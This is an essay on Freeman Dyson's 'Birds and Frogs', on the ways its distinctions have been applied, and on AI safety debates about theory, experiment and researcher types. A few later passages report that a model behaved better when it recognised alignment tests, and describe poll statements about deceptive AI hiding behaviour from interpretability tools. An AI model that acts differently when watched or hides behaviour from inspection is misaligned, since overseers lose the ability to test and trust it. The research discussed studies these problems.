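# Freeman Dyson's "Birds and Frogs" and its use in debates about how to do AI alignment research

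## What Dyson's essay says

Freeman Dyson's 2009 essay *Birds and Frogs* sorts mathematicians into birds, who look for concepts that unify distant parts of the subject, and frogs, who study particular objects in detail and solve problems one at a time. Dyson (1923–2020) trained as a mathematician at Cambridge, became known as a physicist, and spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The American Mathematical Society had invited him to give its Einstein Lecture in October 2008. The lecture did not take place, and the society published the written version in its *Notices* the following February. People have since applied the distinction between birds and frogs outside mathematics, and at least one participant in a debate about AI safety has referred to it.

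Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Theoretical work uses argument, definition and proof, and much of it is informal reasoning about how a very capable system might behave. For example, a theorist might ask under what conditions an agent with a fixed goal would let people switch it off. Empirical work consists of experiments on existing AI systems. A researcher might train a language model to hide a goal, then check whether the available tests can find it. People in the field disagree about how much of each kind of work it needs and who should choose its problems. Dyson's birds and frogs seem to offer terms for these disagreements, but whether they fit depends on what he meant by them, which is less clear than the essay's opening suggests.

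"Mathematics needs both birds and frogs," Dyson writes, because the subject is both broad and deep, and he thinks it stupid to rank one group above the other. He calls himself a frog. He offers little general argument for this view, and most of the essay consists of portraits of mathematicians and physicists, many of whom he knew. Readers have to work out from the portraits what "bird" and "frog" mean.

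### Four contrasts under one pair of names

Dyson's opening image contrasts two kinds of mathematicians by how widely they look and what they look for. Birds survey the whole landscape and look for ideas that tie separate problems together, while frogs see the flowers that grow nearby and look for the details of particular things. These two differences are distinct, though easy to confuse, because a person can know a dozen subjects and never look for a link between them.

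Dyson also applies the distinction to scientific method. "Descartes was a bird, and Bacon was a frog," he writes. In his account, at the start of the seventeenth century Francis Bacon wanted scientists to travel the earth collecting facts until the facts revealed the laws of nature, while René Descartes wanted them to stay at home and deduce the laws by pure thought. Dyson says that English scientists have since tended to be Baconians and French scientists Cartesians. He counts Faraday, Darwin and Rutherford among the Baconians, and Pascal, Laplace and Poincaré among the Cartesians. He also gives exceptions. Newton was a Cartesian at heart, and Marie Curie, who boiled tons of uranium ore to demolish the dogma that atoms are indestructible, was a Baconian. Dyson thinks neither method could have got far alone.

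He also uses the pair to describe who sets a field's direction. Dyson considers two events decisive in twentieth-century mathematics. The first, which he assigns to the Baconian tradition, took place in 1900, when the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of twenty-three unsolved problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The second, which he assigns to the Cartesian tradition, began in the 1930s, when a group in France writing under the name Bourbaki set out to publish textbooks that would give all of mathematics a single framework.

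The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin, whom Dyson admires as a bird, thought Hilbert's famous problems had distracted people from the central themes of mathematics. He argued that people usually solve a problem by applying old ideas in new ways, whereas new ideas grow within research programmes, such as Bourbaki's or the Langlands programme, which seeks to unify number theory with geometry. Dyson reports this opinion with respect, but he judges Hilbert's problems enormously successful because almost all of them, including some that nobody has solved, stimulated new ideas.

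### How the contrasts fare on Dyson's own cases

In Dyson's essay, a bird might be someone who looks widely, unifies ideas, reasons from pure thought, or founds programmes and poses problems for others, and Dyson never says which of these matters most.

Dyson's model frog is Abram Besicovitch, who supervised him at Cambridge. Besicovitch became famous for solving the Kakeya problem, which the Japanese mathematician Sōichi Kakeya posed in 1917. The problem is to find the smallest area that a needle of length one can sweep out as it turns through a full circle on a flat surface, sliding freely. Spinning the needle about its midpoint covers a disc of area π/4, or about 0.79. The needle can also turn inside a three-pointed curve called a hypocycloid, touching the curve all the way round, which takes half that area, π/8. This picture was so elegant that most people assumed it was the best possible.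 Besicovitch proved that there is no smallest area, because for any positive number ε the needle can turn round inside a region of area less than ε. The construction now usual in textbooks cuts a triangle into many thin slivers and slides them over one another, so that they overlap heavily but still contain a needle in every direction the triangle did. The needle moves from one sliver to the next along long, very narrow detours that add almost no area.

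As Dyson describes him, Besicovitch is a frog because he took a concrete question with few ties to the rest of mathematics and built the answer piece by piece out of simple elements. His work was pure mathematics and involved no experiments, and some of his theorems were very general. In three papers published between 1928 and 1939, he proved that every linearly measurable set of points in the plane, a broad class, splits into a part that looks like a collection of continuous curves and a part that looks nothing like a curve, whose shadow has zero length in almost every direction.

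The physicist and mathematician Hermann Weyl is the model bird. In 1918 Weyl tried to unify gravity with electromagnetism using what he called gauge fields. He proposed that the length of an object might depend on the path it travelled. Einstein publicly rejected the theory, which had no testable consequences, and Weyl moved on to other things. By 1929 others had invented quantum mechanics, and Weyl saw that gauge fields fitted far better there. He only had to replace real numbers with complex ones, so that the path affected the phase of a particle's wave function instead of a length. The gauge field then turned out to be the electromagnetic potential, and the conservation of electric charge followed from a symmetry of the theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills later extended the idea into the framework on which physicists built the Standard Model of particles. Weyl fits the description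 of a bird on all four contrasts, since he ranged widely, wanted unity, worked by pure thought, and started something that others carried on.

Dyson's own case suggests that working in several fields is not enough to make someone a bird. He published on number theory and on the quantum theory of radiation in the same year, and Weyl, one of the few people who knew both fields well, welcomed him to Princeton hoping he would be another bird. Dyson disappointed him. He writes that he poked around in many mud-holes but looked at them one at a time.

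John von Neumann is a larger example of the same point. He worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers, but Dyson classes him as a frog for applying great technical skill to problems in one field after another. That label is hard to defend. Von Neumann's theory of operators gave quantum mechanics its mathematical foundation, and Dyson compares this to Newton's invention of the calculus. Elsewhere in the essay, Dyson lists the calculus among the concepts that link one world of ideas with another, and he describes making such links as the work of birds, so von Neumann counts as a bird by that standard.

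Dyson calls himself a frog, but he arguably did a bird's work too. His best-known work in physics, from 1949, showed that the very different-looking versions of quantum electrodynamics developed by Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were one theory. The Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond* recounts a later episode at Princeton, when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery told Dyson over tea about a result connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Dyson recognised the formula from his own work on random matrices, which physicists had used to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. This is a clear example of joining two distant subjects, but Dyson does not mention it in the essay.

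Dyson calls Hilbert a bird who flew high over the whole territory but addressed his problems to the frogs, who would solve them one at a time. So a bird led what Dyson counts as the great Baconian event of the century. It also means that some people can write an agenda while others solve the problems on it, and that the two groups need each other.

In Dyson's account of string theory, both the birds and the frogs work entirely in theory, so the distinction between them doesn't depend on experiment. The birds are Edward Witten, Juan Maldacena and the others who created the theory. The frogs are the thousands of physicists (too many, he fears) who work out the fine details of structures that the birds first saw. None of them can test the theory by experiment, and Dyson says that it remains detached from the rest of physics.

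Dyson's distinction between birds and frogs is different from the one between theorists and experimenters. His passage on Bacon and Descartes can suggest that the two match, as can his later description of the fifty years after Weyl's death as a golden age of experimental physics and astronomy, and hence for frogs. Experimenters are often frogs in the essay, but many of its frogs do no experiments, and Dyson, who counts himself a frog, cared a great deal about proof. He complains that chaos, a field rich in numerical data and beautiful pictures, has too few theorems, and he says that people do not fully understand their own concepts until they can prove rigorous theorems about them. He prefers one short proof, by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke in 1975, to a thousand of the pictures. Li and Yorke showed that if repeating a certain kind of mapping of an interval produces an orbit that returns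 to its start after exactly three steps, then the mapping also has chaotic orbits.

The contrast between unifying and particular work fits Dyson's labels best. Birds look for ideas that connect several things, while frogs try to understand one thing thoroughly. Even with this contrast, it is unclear whether von Neumann and Dyson himself are birds or frogs.

### What each style costs

Dyson uses a failure of his own to illustrate the drawback of being a frog. In 1943 he heard the mathematician Mary Cartwright lecture on the van der Pol equation, which describes the amplifiers that fed power to early radar transmitters. The transmitters behaved erratically, and the Air Force blamed the manufacturers. Cartwright showed that the erratic behavior came from the equation itself. Its solutions were what mathematicians now call chaotic, meaning that motions that start close together move apart exponentially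 fast.

Seven years later Dyson heard von Neumann explain how to control the weather. A computer would divide the atmosphere into stable regions, which meteorologists could predict, and unstable regions, which they could control. Aeroplanes carrying smoke generators would warm or cool the right patch of air to push an unstable region in whatever direction people wanted. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. The plan fails if the unstable regions are chaotic, because a small push then only replaces one unpredictable motion with another. Dyson had already heard the relevant mathematics from Cartwright, but it did not occur to him that radar amplifiers had anything to do with the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in the equations of the atmosphere in 1963, six years after von Neumann died.

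Dyson thinks he would probably have seen the connection if he had been a bird. He is judging in hindsight, and we can't tell from one anecdote how often frogs miss such connections. But his explanation is plausible, because someone who works on problems one at a time has little occasion to compare a radar equation with a weather forecast.

Dyson's other story about the limits of frogs is weaker. In 1954 the organisers of the International Congress in Amsterdam asked von Neumann to do for the second half of the century what Hilbert had done for the first, and announced a lecture on unsolved problems. Von Neumann instead gave an old talk on operators from the 1930s. Someone in the audience called out "warmed-up soup" in German, and von Neumann left without taking questions. Dyson attributes the failure to von Neumann being a frog whom everyone expected to fly like a bird. But he also offers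 a more ordinary explanation, which could apply equally to a bird. Von Neumann had probably agreed to the lecture years before, was busy with other work, and forgot to prepare it.

Dyson's main example against the birds is Bourbaki. The group gave mathematics a logical coherence that it had lacked, and in doing so moved the emphasis from concrete examples to abstract generalities. It counted only what was in its textbooks as mathematics, which excluded the examples. Dyson thought the great loss was surprise. He illustrates this with Erwin Schrödinger, who in 1926 was trying to unify mechanics with optics. Schrödinger wrote down an equation for a moving particle, but it looked like the equation for heat spreading through a solid, which made no sense. Then he put the square root of minus one into it. The heat equation became a wave equation, and its solutions matched the orbits in Niels Bohr's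 model of the atom. Mathematicians had for a century regarded complex numbers as a useful human invention, but they turned out to be fundamental to physics.

The example only partly supports Dyson, because he calls Schrödinger a bird, and Schrödinger's taste for unity did not stop him from stumbling on something unforeseen. Dyson's complaint is better read as an objection to a programme that decides in advance what belongs to the subject, but even on that reading he names no discovery that Bourbaki prevented or delayed.

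### Frogs and the Riemann hypothesis

Dyson thought frogs should take on large questions too. His boldest suggestion is that they attack the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in pure mathematics. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to the rest of the complex plane. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have the form ½ + ik, where k is a real number, so they lie on one straight line.

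Physicists knew quasi-crystals as metal alloys with a kind of symmetry that ordinary crystals cannot have. Dyson defines a quasi-crystal mathematically as a set of separate points whose Fourier transform, the breakdown of the pattern into pure frequencies, also consists of separate points. An ordinary crystal satisfies this definition because its points repeat at regular intervals. Dyson is interested in the fact that some irregular sets also satisfy it, and that the zeros of the zeta function appear to be one of them. *Quasicrystals and the Riemann Hypothesis* (Baez, 2013) describes a simple way to see this. Matt McIrvin added up one wave for each of the first ten thousand zeros and plotted the result. The plot had sharp spikes at the logarithms of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which are primes or powers of primes, but none at the logarithm of 6, which is neither.

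Dyson proposed to work backwards from this by setting the zeta function aside and trying to list and classify every one-dimensional quasi-crystal. The next step would be to search the list for one whose properties identify it with the zeros of the zeta function. Everything on the list is by definition a set of points on a line, so a match would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Collecting and classifying specimens is Baconian work, and Dyson left it as "an exercise for the young frogs in the audience". He also called the scheme an idle dream and the classification horrendously difficult.

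The scheme was flawed as well as difficult. Baez concluded that the zeros do not literally meet Dyson's definition, because the exact formula that relates them to the primes contains a smooth term as well as the spikes. Mathematicians have since classified part of what Dyson wanted classified. Pavel Kurasov and Peter Sarnak found a way to construct one-dimensional quasi-crystals from a special class of polynomials. Alon and Vinzant (2023), in *Gap distributions of Fourier quasicrystals via Lee-Yang polynomials*, report that this method produces every one-dimensional quasi-crystal whose points carry whole-number weights, under a somewhat stricter definition than Dyson's. The zeta zeros are not among these, because the points in such quasi-crystals keep a constant average density along the line, while the zeta zeros get closer together further out. Gonçalves, Kerr and colleagues (2026), in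 *The Riemann zeta function at the zeros of real-rooted trigonometric polynomials*, prove that in the long run at most two-thirds of the points in any such quasi-crystal can coincide with zeta zeros, and they expect the true number of coincidences to be finite. The classification has still become a subject in its own right, and Kurasov quoted Dyson's remark about the richness of the one-dimensional case in *Aperiodic crystals*, a June 2026 conference talk.

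The eventual proof took a different route. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument puts an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and that a zero off the line would violate this bound. According to the illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the bound comes from the theory of automorphic forms and from Galois representations. Neither account mentions a catalogue of quasi-crystals.

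## How writers on AI safety have used the distinction

Dyson's terms reached people working on AI safety through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that hosted much of the early debate on AI safety. *DRAFT: Three Intellectual Temperaments* introduced the terms there. It opens with a long quotation from *Birds and Frogs* and adds a third animal, the beaver, but it is about mathematicians and makes no argument about AI. The author was probably the mathematician Jonah Sinick, writing in late 2010. Sinick had published *Vanity and Ambition in Mathematics* on LessWrong that October, and Baez (2010) recommended it in a blog post of the same title. Sinick's essay and the draft both thank Laurens Gunnarsen, and the sequence of LessWrong's web addresses puts the draft shortly after Sinick's essay.

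### Dyson's pair and its relatives

The author takes the distinction between birds and frogs seriously mainly because other mathematicians had come up with similar pairs. But those pairs differ from Dyson's more than the author acknowledges in the draft.

Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, separates mathematicians whose central aim is to solve problems from those who care more about building and understanding theories. Unlike Dyson, he offers a test for readers who are unsure where they belong. They can consider whether "the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better" or whether people seek understanding so that they can solve more problems. Gowers expects most mathematicians to see some truth in both statements but to agree more strongly with one. The test depends on whether someone's goal is understanding or solving problems, whereas Dyson's opening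 image is about how widely someone looks, so someone who spends a career building the theory of one narrow subject is a theory builder by Gowers's test but not obviously one of Dyson's birds.

Gian-Carlo Rota's version of the distinction, in *Indiscrete Thoughts*, is about what people admire. His problem solver wants to be the first to find a correct proof of something others had given up on, doesn't mind if the proof is clumsy, and is suspicious of new theories. His theorizer hopes to find a theory that makes the old problems irrelevant, and values definitions above theorems. Rota would hire a problem solver to help him send a rocket into space and a theorizer to educate his child. The draft describes these portraits as exaggerated but roughly right. They fit Dyson badly, since he called himself a frog but filled his essay with admiration for Weyl and Manin.

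Felix Klein, lecturing in 1908, described three plans by which mathematics develops. Under plan A, mathematicians develop each field separately and borrow as little as possible from its neighbours. Under plan B, they combine the fields and look for a single point of view on several of them. Under plan C, they rely on algorithms, or orderly formal calculation, which Klein thought could go beyond the mathematician's insight. He said that in the early days of calculus, such calculation had forced new ideas on people before anyone could justify them.

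The draft matches plan A with frogs, plan B with birds and plan C with beavers. Plan B fits Dyson's birds well. Plan A fits his frogs poorly because its ideal is to turn each field into a logically closed system, which sounds more like Bourbaki. Following Klein, the author classes Cauchy and Weierstrass as frogs for their rigorous work on the foundations of analysis, but that work is not what Dyson meant by solving problems one at a time.

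The beaver comes from Doron Zeilberger's *Opinion 95* (2009), a reply to Dyson written in the month Dyson's essay appeared. Zeilberger's beavers build the algorithms and computer algebra systems that other mathematicians use, and he thought them more important than birds and frogs. His example was Bruno Buchberger, who found the standard algorithm for computing Gröbner bases, a tool for handling systems of polynomial equations. Zeilberger considered it close to a scandal that the Austrian Academy of Science had not made Buchberger a member. He also objected to some of Dyson's labels, writing that Dyson had "grossly exaggerated" in calling von Neumann and himself frogs, and that Bacon was really the greatest bird of all because he had commanded everyone to be a frog. Zeilberger thought that many people are both, and that there are few pure cases such as Rota (a bird) and Paul Erdős (a frog).

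### Temperaments and the trouble with beavers

The original part of the draft is a list of personality traits. Birds strike the author as open to experience, unconventional and emotionally sensitive, with a taste for art, philosophy, religion and geometry. Frogs seem conservative and attentive to detail, remember many facts, and can concentrate on one problem for a very long time. Beavers enjoy puzzles, board games such as Go, logic and algorithms, and work best with steady feedback. The list also says beavers are interested in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. People on LessWrong who worried about AI discussed that puzzle a great deal.

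The evidence for all this is anecdotal. Among the birds, André Weil studied Sanskrit, and Alexander Grothendieck hesitated between mathematics and the piano. Harold Davenport, a frog, used to say that all change is for the worse, and he never flew. The author calls these remarks speculation and admits to being less sure about beavers. Famous people picked to illustrate a type can't show that the type exists, because nobody has counted how many frogs also have interests outside mathematics.

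The classification of Terence Tao shows how loose the labels are. The author lists him among the beavers, partly for his interest in a logic puzzle. But a commenter's example of a typical frog's question was whether the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, which Tao and Ben Green answered by proving that they do.

Most objections in the comments were to the beaver. One reader saw beavers as birds who like algorithms instead of theorems, and another thought the type had more to do with rigour and logic than with computation. A third said that Zeilberger meant to praise computational tools but ended up claiming that toolmakers have a distinct personality. This seems right, since Zeilberger defined beavers by what they make and gave them no temperament. The author partly conceded the point and suggested that there might be one scale from bird to frog and a separate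 one for how much of a beaver someone is, so a toolmaker could also be a bird or a frog. The author also agreed to cut the beaver back to a brief mention in the finished essay.

### The 2012 recruiting dispute

The draft became part of an argument about AI safety in June 2012. The Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, hoped to host a team that would build a "Friendly" AI, one both highly capable and safe for humanity. On 6 June its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a plan for recruiting the team, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). The members would have to create a lot of new mathematics, so he wanted people at about the level of medallists in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, unusually rational and deeply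 committed to reducing the risk from AI. Muehlhauser suspected that almost nobody alive met every condition. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these to change, so he proposed to find people who had it and teach them about rationality and AI risk. The institute would then give three-month trials to the most suitable of those who became committed to reducing that risk.

A young mathematician new to the forum suggested that it might be much cheaper to accept more average mathematicians who met the other conditions. The mathematician wrote that a new theory needs a few people with lots of creative ideas and many more who can understand and develop those ideas, until one of the creative people can see what is missing. On 7 June someone replied with a link to the draft and added that contest winners probably don't have the mix of personalities that a Friendly AI team would want.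 The mathematician agreed and said they had been thinking of that analogy (apparently birds and frogs) but hadn't been sure people there would know it.

The person who posted the link also said that a Fields medallist had compared mathematics contests to spelling bees, whose winners may have no talent for writing. As an alternative, the institute could choose safe problems that resembled the dangerous ones, offer them to anyone, and invite whoever did best to join the real work. Or it could approach established researchers.

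The argument about temperament works only if contests favour some types over others, a claim that neither the comment nor the draft makes. They might. Olympiad contestants solve six problems that other people have chosen, in two sessions of four and a half hours, and nothing in the format rewards noticing that two distant subjects are related. Many of the problems come from combinatorics and elementary number theory, which the draft associates with frogs. But a contest that favours one type need not shut out another. Peter Scholze, who is famous for building theories that connect number theory with geometry, won three gold medals.

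Another commenter worried that the institute seemed to be planning a team with one philosophically minded person like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main theorist, and only mathematicians besides. The commenter asked why the split was not closer to half and half, and who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. In the commenter's view, the institute should not build the team if it could not recruit a second such person. This complaint is more specific than the one about birds and frogs because it identifies a way the team could fail. It also rests on a different distinction, since a philosopher can be as narrow as any mathematician.

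One defender of contests, who had helped select students for a summer programme called SPARC, said that contests miss many equally able people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. Someone else suggested past research as a better guide. The reply was that young people seldom have any, and that when they do, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided them through it. Muehlhauser had in any case asked for people at the level of a medallist, with or without a medal. This leaves the objection about temperament unanswered, because contests could be the best early sign of ability and still produce a team of people who think alike.

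One commenter rejected the search for mathematicians, arguing that the Wright brothers had relied on a wind tunnel and needed little mathematics, and that the inventors of advanced AI would probably resemble them. Others cited public-key cryptography, a technology that began as pure mathematics, though neither side used Dyson's terms.

### After 2012

Uses of Dyson's distinction by people writing about AI safety after 2012 are hard to find, though this is based on only three web queries. The closest result was *Two types of mathematician reference list* (2018), a blogger's collection of similar distinctions, which includes birds and frogs but is about mathematicians. Such queries can easily miss a remark in a comment thread or an interview. On present evidence, the distinction has played a very small part in the field's debates.

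The physicist Max Tegmark also writes of "bird" and "frog" perspectives, but he means two ways of seeing the same universe, not two types of researcher. The bird perspective is the view of a mathematical structure from outside, and the frog perspective is the view of an observer living inside it.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

People in AI safety have also sorted researchers into types without using Dyson's distinction. The most developed scheme comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff asked 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, whom they wanted to hire. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports the results using three types of researcher. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link experimental work with theory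 and choose experiments based on their own ideas. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many experiments quickly and learn from each. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Iterators were the most widely wanted. The safety teams at large AI companies wanted them because they had long backlogs of experiments. Small organisations wanted them because most had formed around one connector's ideas and had little use for another connector. Organisations with between ten and thirty staff put amplifiers first. Only academics showed much more interest in connectors. One of the report's writers added in the comments that many interviewees had said something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". A reader compared the interviews to asking a company how many chief executives it would like. The answers describe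 what existing employers wanted in 2024, which is not quite the same as what the field needed.

yams and colleagues acknowledge several earlier classifications by AI safety researchers, among them John Wentworth's theorists, experimentalists and distillators and Vanessa Kosoy's prosers and poets. Dyson's is not on the list, and the types do not line up with his. Connectors have something in common with birds, in that both join things that other people keep apart. But most connectors can also design and run experiments, and Dyson has no counterpart to the amplifier. The MATS scheme, for its part, has little room for a pure theorist. Its writers concentrated on safety research grounded in experiment, because they saw few jobs for anyone else.

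A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, commented that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested, and that one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without them. A MATS writer replied that a research engineer is more or less an iterator with different technical skills. As in the earlier argument about beavers on LessWrong, people agreed that someone had to build the tools but disagreed about whether tool builders were a separate type.

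MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Demand for amplifiers was growing too. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS said training them was an easy way to build up the field. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, a member of the MATS team said nobody had checked formally. Their impression was that the three types remained useful, but that AI companies now wanted people who combined the connector's judgement with the iterator's speed.

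## Does it fit the disputes over theory, experiment and agendas?

Most people who argue about theory and experiment in alignment research, or about who should choose its problems, do not cite Dyson. His distinction might still describe what divides them, but only if the two sides differ in how widely they look or in what kind of understanding they want, and that difference explains their disagreement.

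### What experiments can show about later systems

In a 2022 LessWrong discussion of the gap between AI safety and mainstream AI research, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover was empirical. She then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work in AI safety. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. The main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and she disclosed that its founder was her husband.

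At least two readers disagreed strongly. Another participant was surprised by this and suggested that even if the field needed theory most in 2022, its needs would change as people came to agree on more. The participant noted that researchers had done far more work on optics after 1800 than before, and far more on computer science after 1970 than before. This comparison shows that most of a field's work can come after its foundations, but not that the later work is mostly experimental. For example, the theory of NP-completeness, which shows that a huge range of computing problems are equivalent in difficulty, dates from 1971.

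Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that, except for work on making models' inner workings transparent, five years of empirical alignment research had mainly made AI more capable and had achieved almost nothing on alignment. Cotra answered that he was looking for the wrong kind of benefit. In her view, a project that trains AI systems to find dangers in each other's output may teach an outside reader nothing new about the problem, but it gives a company skills and tools it will need later.

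Cotra preferred experiments to theory, but she still valued some theory. She credited early writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom with showing that there was a problem, and compared them to the founders of a company, who often end up with about a tenth of the shares. She valued the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, well above later attempts at solutions by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). So within theory, she preferred a sweeping argument to detailed mathematics.

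In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, made a more general case against relying on experiments. Some people had cited studies of language models as evidence that older fears about AI were misplaced. Ruthenis objected that the algorithms inside present models might not include everything that would happen inside a much more capable mind, so the models' limits are weak evidence about the limits of such a mind. The only powerful general intelligences we can observe are humans, and humans do plan, deceive and pursue goals over many years.

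Alex Turner, who had helped develop a theory of how training shapes a network's values, objected to the comparison with humans because most humans also care about other people, so the same example could support a hopeful forecast. He thought an analogy was useful only if the same mechanism operated in both cases. An analog computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern them both, but nobody had shown which mechanism humans and future AI systems would share. Another critic accepted that a chatbot's good behaviour provides little evidence about later systems, but thought careful experiments on models deliberately built with a flaw could provide a good deal. Ruthenis conceded that the original claim of "nearly no data" had been partly a provocation, and thought both sides had about equally little evidence.

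Tom McGrath, who had recently left Google DeepMind, explained why theoretical safety work did not excite him. He contrasted "rationalists", who reason from first principles, with "empiricists", a distinction close to Dyson's between Cartesians and Baconians. If theorists fear a sudden jump in AI's abilities, he wrote, an empiricist will look for smaller jumps in existing networks and study them. He said he would change his approach if all the important risks lay beyond some sharp break, since experiments done before it would look like a waste of time. Theory might also deserve more effort if dangerous systems were close and people knew what the problems were but had no idea how to solve them.

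### Where researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the field had many more experiments, but researchers still disagreed about how well the results would apply to future systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned. He said it would be a close decision whether to trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human. But he was still very worried about later systems. Someone can therefore accept all the experimental results and still doubt that they will hold for later models.

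The results have also become harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical option. When researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

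Polls in 2026 covered similar doubts. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) works on giving AI systems compassion for all sentient beings. Its *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the answers of 14 invited researchers and of readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. Among the forum's readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal mechanisms, while the invited researchers were nearly evenly split.

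CaML also asked both groups whether benchmarks would become useless because models recognise them, whether most current evidence of misalignment comes from models playing a role, and whether people underrate research on how language models learn compared with work on instilling particular behaviours. In an earlier round, *Community polls on alignment controversies*, CaML asked whether robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text.

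None of these statements is directly about whether the field needs theory or experiment more. One respondent commented that people neglect agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice are, and that barely anyone is trying. The polls cannot show how common that view is. A reader counted about five of the 14 researchers as working mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and respondents often disagreed about what a statement meant. Still, the people who set out to list the field's controversies in 2026 included several about what tests and observed misbehaviour prove.

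### Evidence is a different matter from scope

Much of this dispute is about whether results from present models will hold for much more capable ones. That is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a researcher prefers unity or detail. Habryka's complaint is instead about a side effect of empirical work, and Cotra's reply was about what makes such work useful, but a preference for unity or detail doesn't settle those points either.

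Dyson, by contrast, sorts people by what they look for and how much ground they cover. In recent alignment research, both theorists and experimenters include people who look widely and people who look closely, so his distinction does not help with disputes between theory and experiment.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), a very broad piece of theory by two MIT economists, uses a single model for firms that train employees, families that bring up children and companies that train AI. A trainer chooses some situations and prescribes what the learner should do in them. The learner then adopts a new bias, chosen to keep down a weighted average of its losses under its old and new preferences, and follows that bias everywhere else. The trainer usually does best to over-correct. For instance, a shop whose new assistant gives refunds too freely might train the assistant to be stricter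 than the shop wants, so that the assistant's habits are about right in cases the training didn't cover. The model also implies that malleability in the learner helps when the trainer knows which biases are possible and full alignment is among them, but can otherwise do harm.

Theory can also be narrow. MIRI's work on logical inductors, one of the attempts that Cotra valued less, is about how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. A recent example is *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which examines how a trait can spread through a model even though nobody is rewarding the model for it. It explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor w, which must average 1, and let z be the amount of the trait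 in an answer. The average level of the trait then changes by exactly Cov(w, z), the covariance between the two.

In the paper's toy model, reward depends only on an answer's quality, but the trait still becomes more common if it happens to correlate with quality, and less common if the correlation is negative. If no answer shows the trait, z is always zero and training cannot produce it. The paper is a less pure case than logical inductors because it also includes a test on small language models and uses a formula from biology, which is the kind of link that Dyson's birds look for.

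A study by Anthropic's interpretability team is a clear example of narrow experiment. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to the model's attention heads, the parts that pick out relevant text. An internal signal for harm interacted with one for refusal, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93%.

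Experiments can support sweeping claims too. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire on superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata audited the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He concluded that neural networks in general mostly don't rely on superposition, though one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim. If he is right, understanding a whole network may be much easier than people had assumed. Africa describes this as a working hypothesis and its most optimistic form as highly speculative.

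These cases show that scope does not always predict method, but not how often it fails to. Even if a survey found that most theorists had broad interests, it would not show whether experiments on present models are a good guide to later ones.

Some researchers are combining theory with experiment to make that question easier to answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines. They hope measurements will give people a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal.

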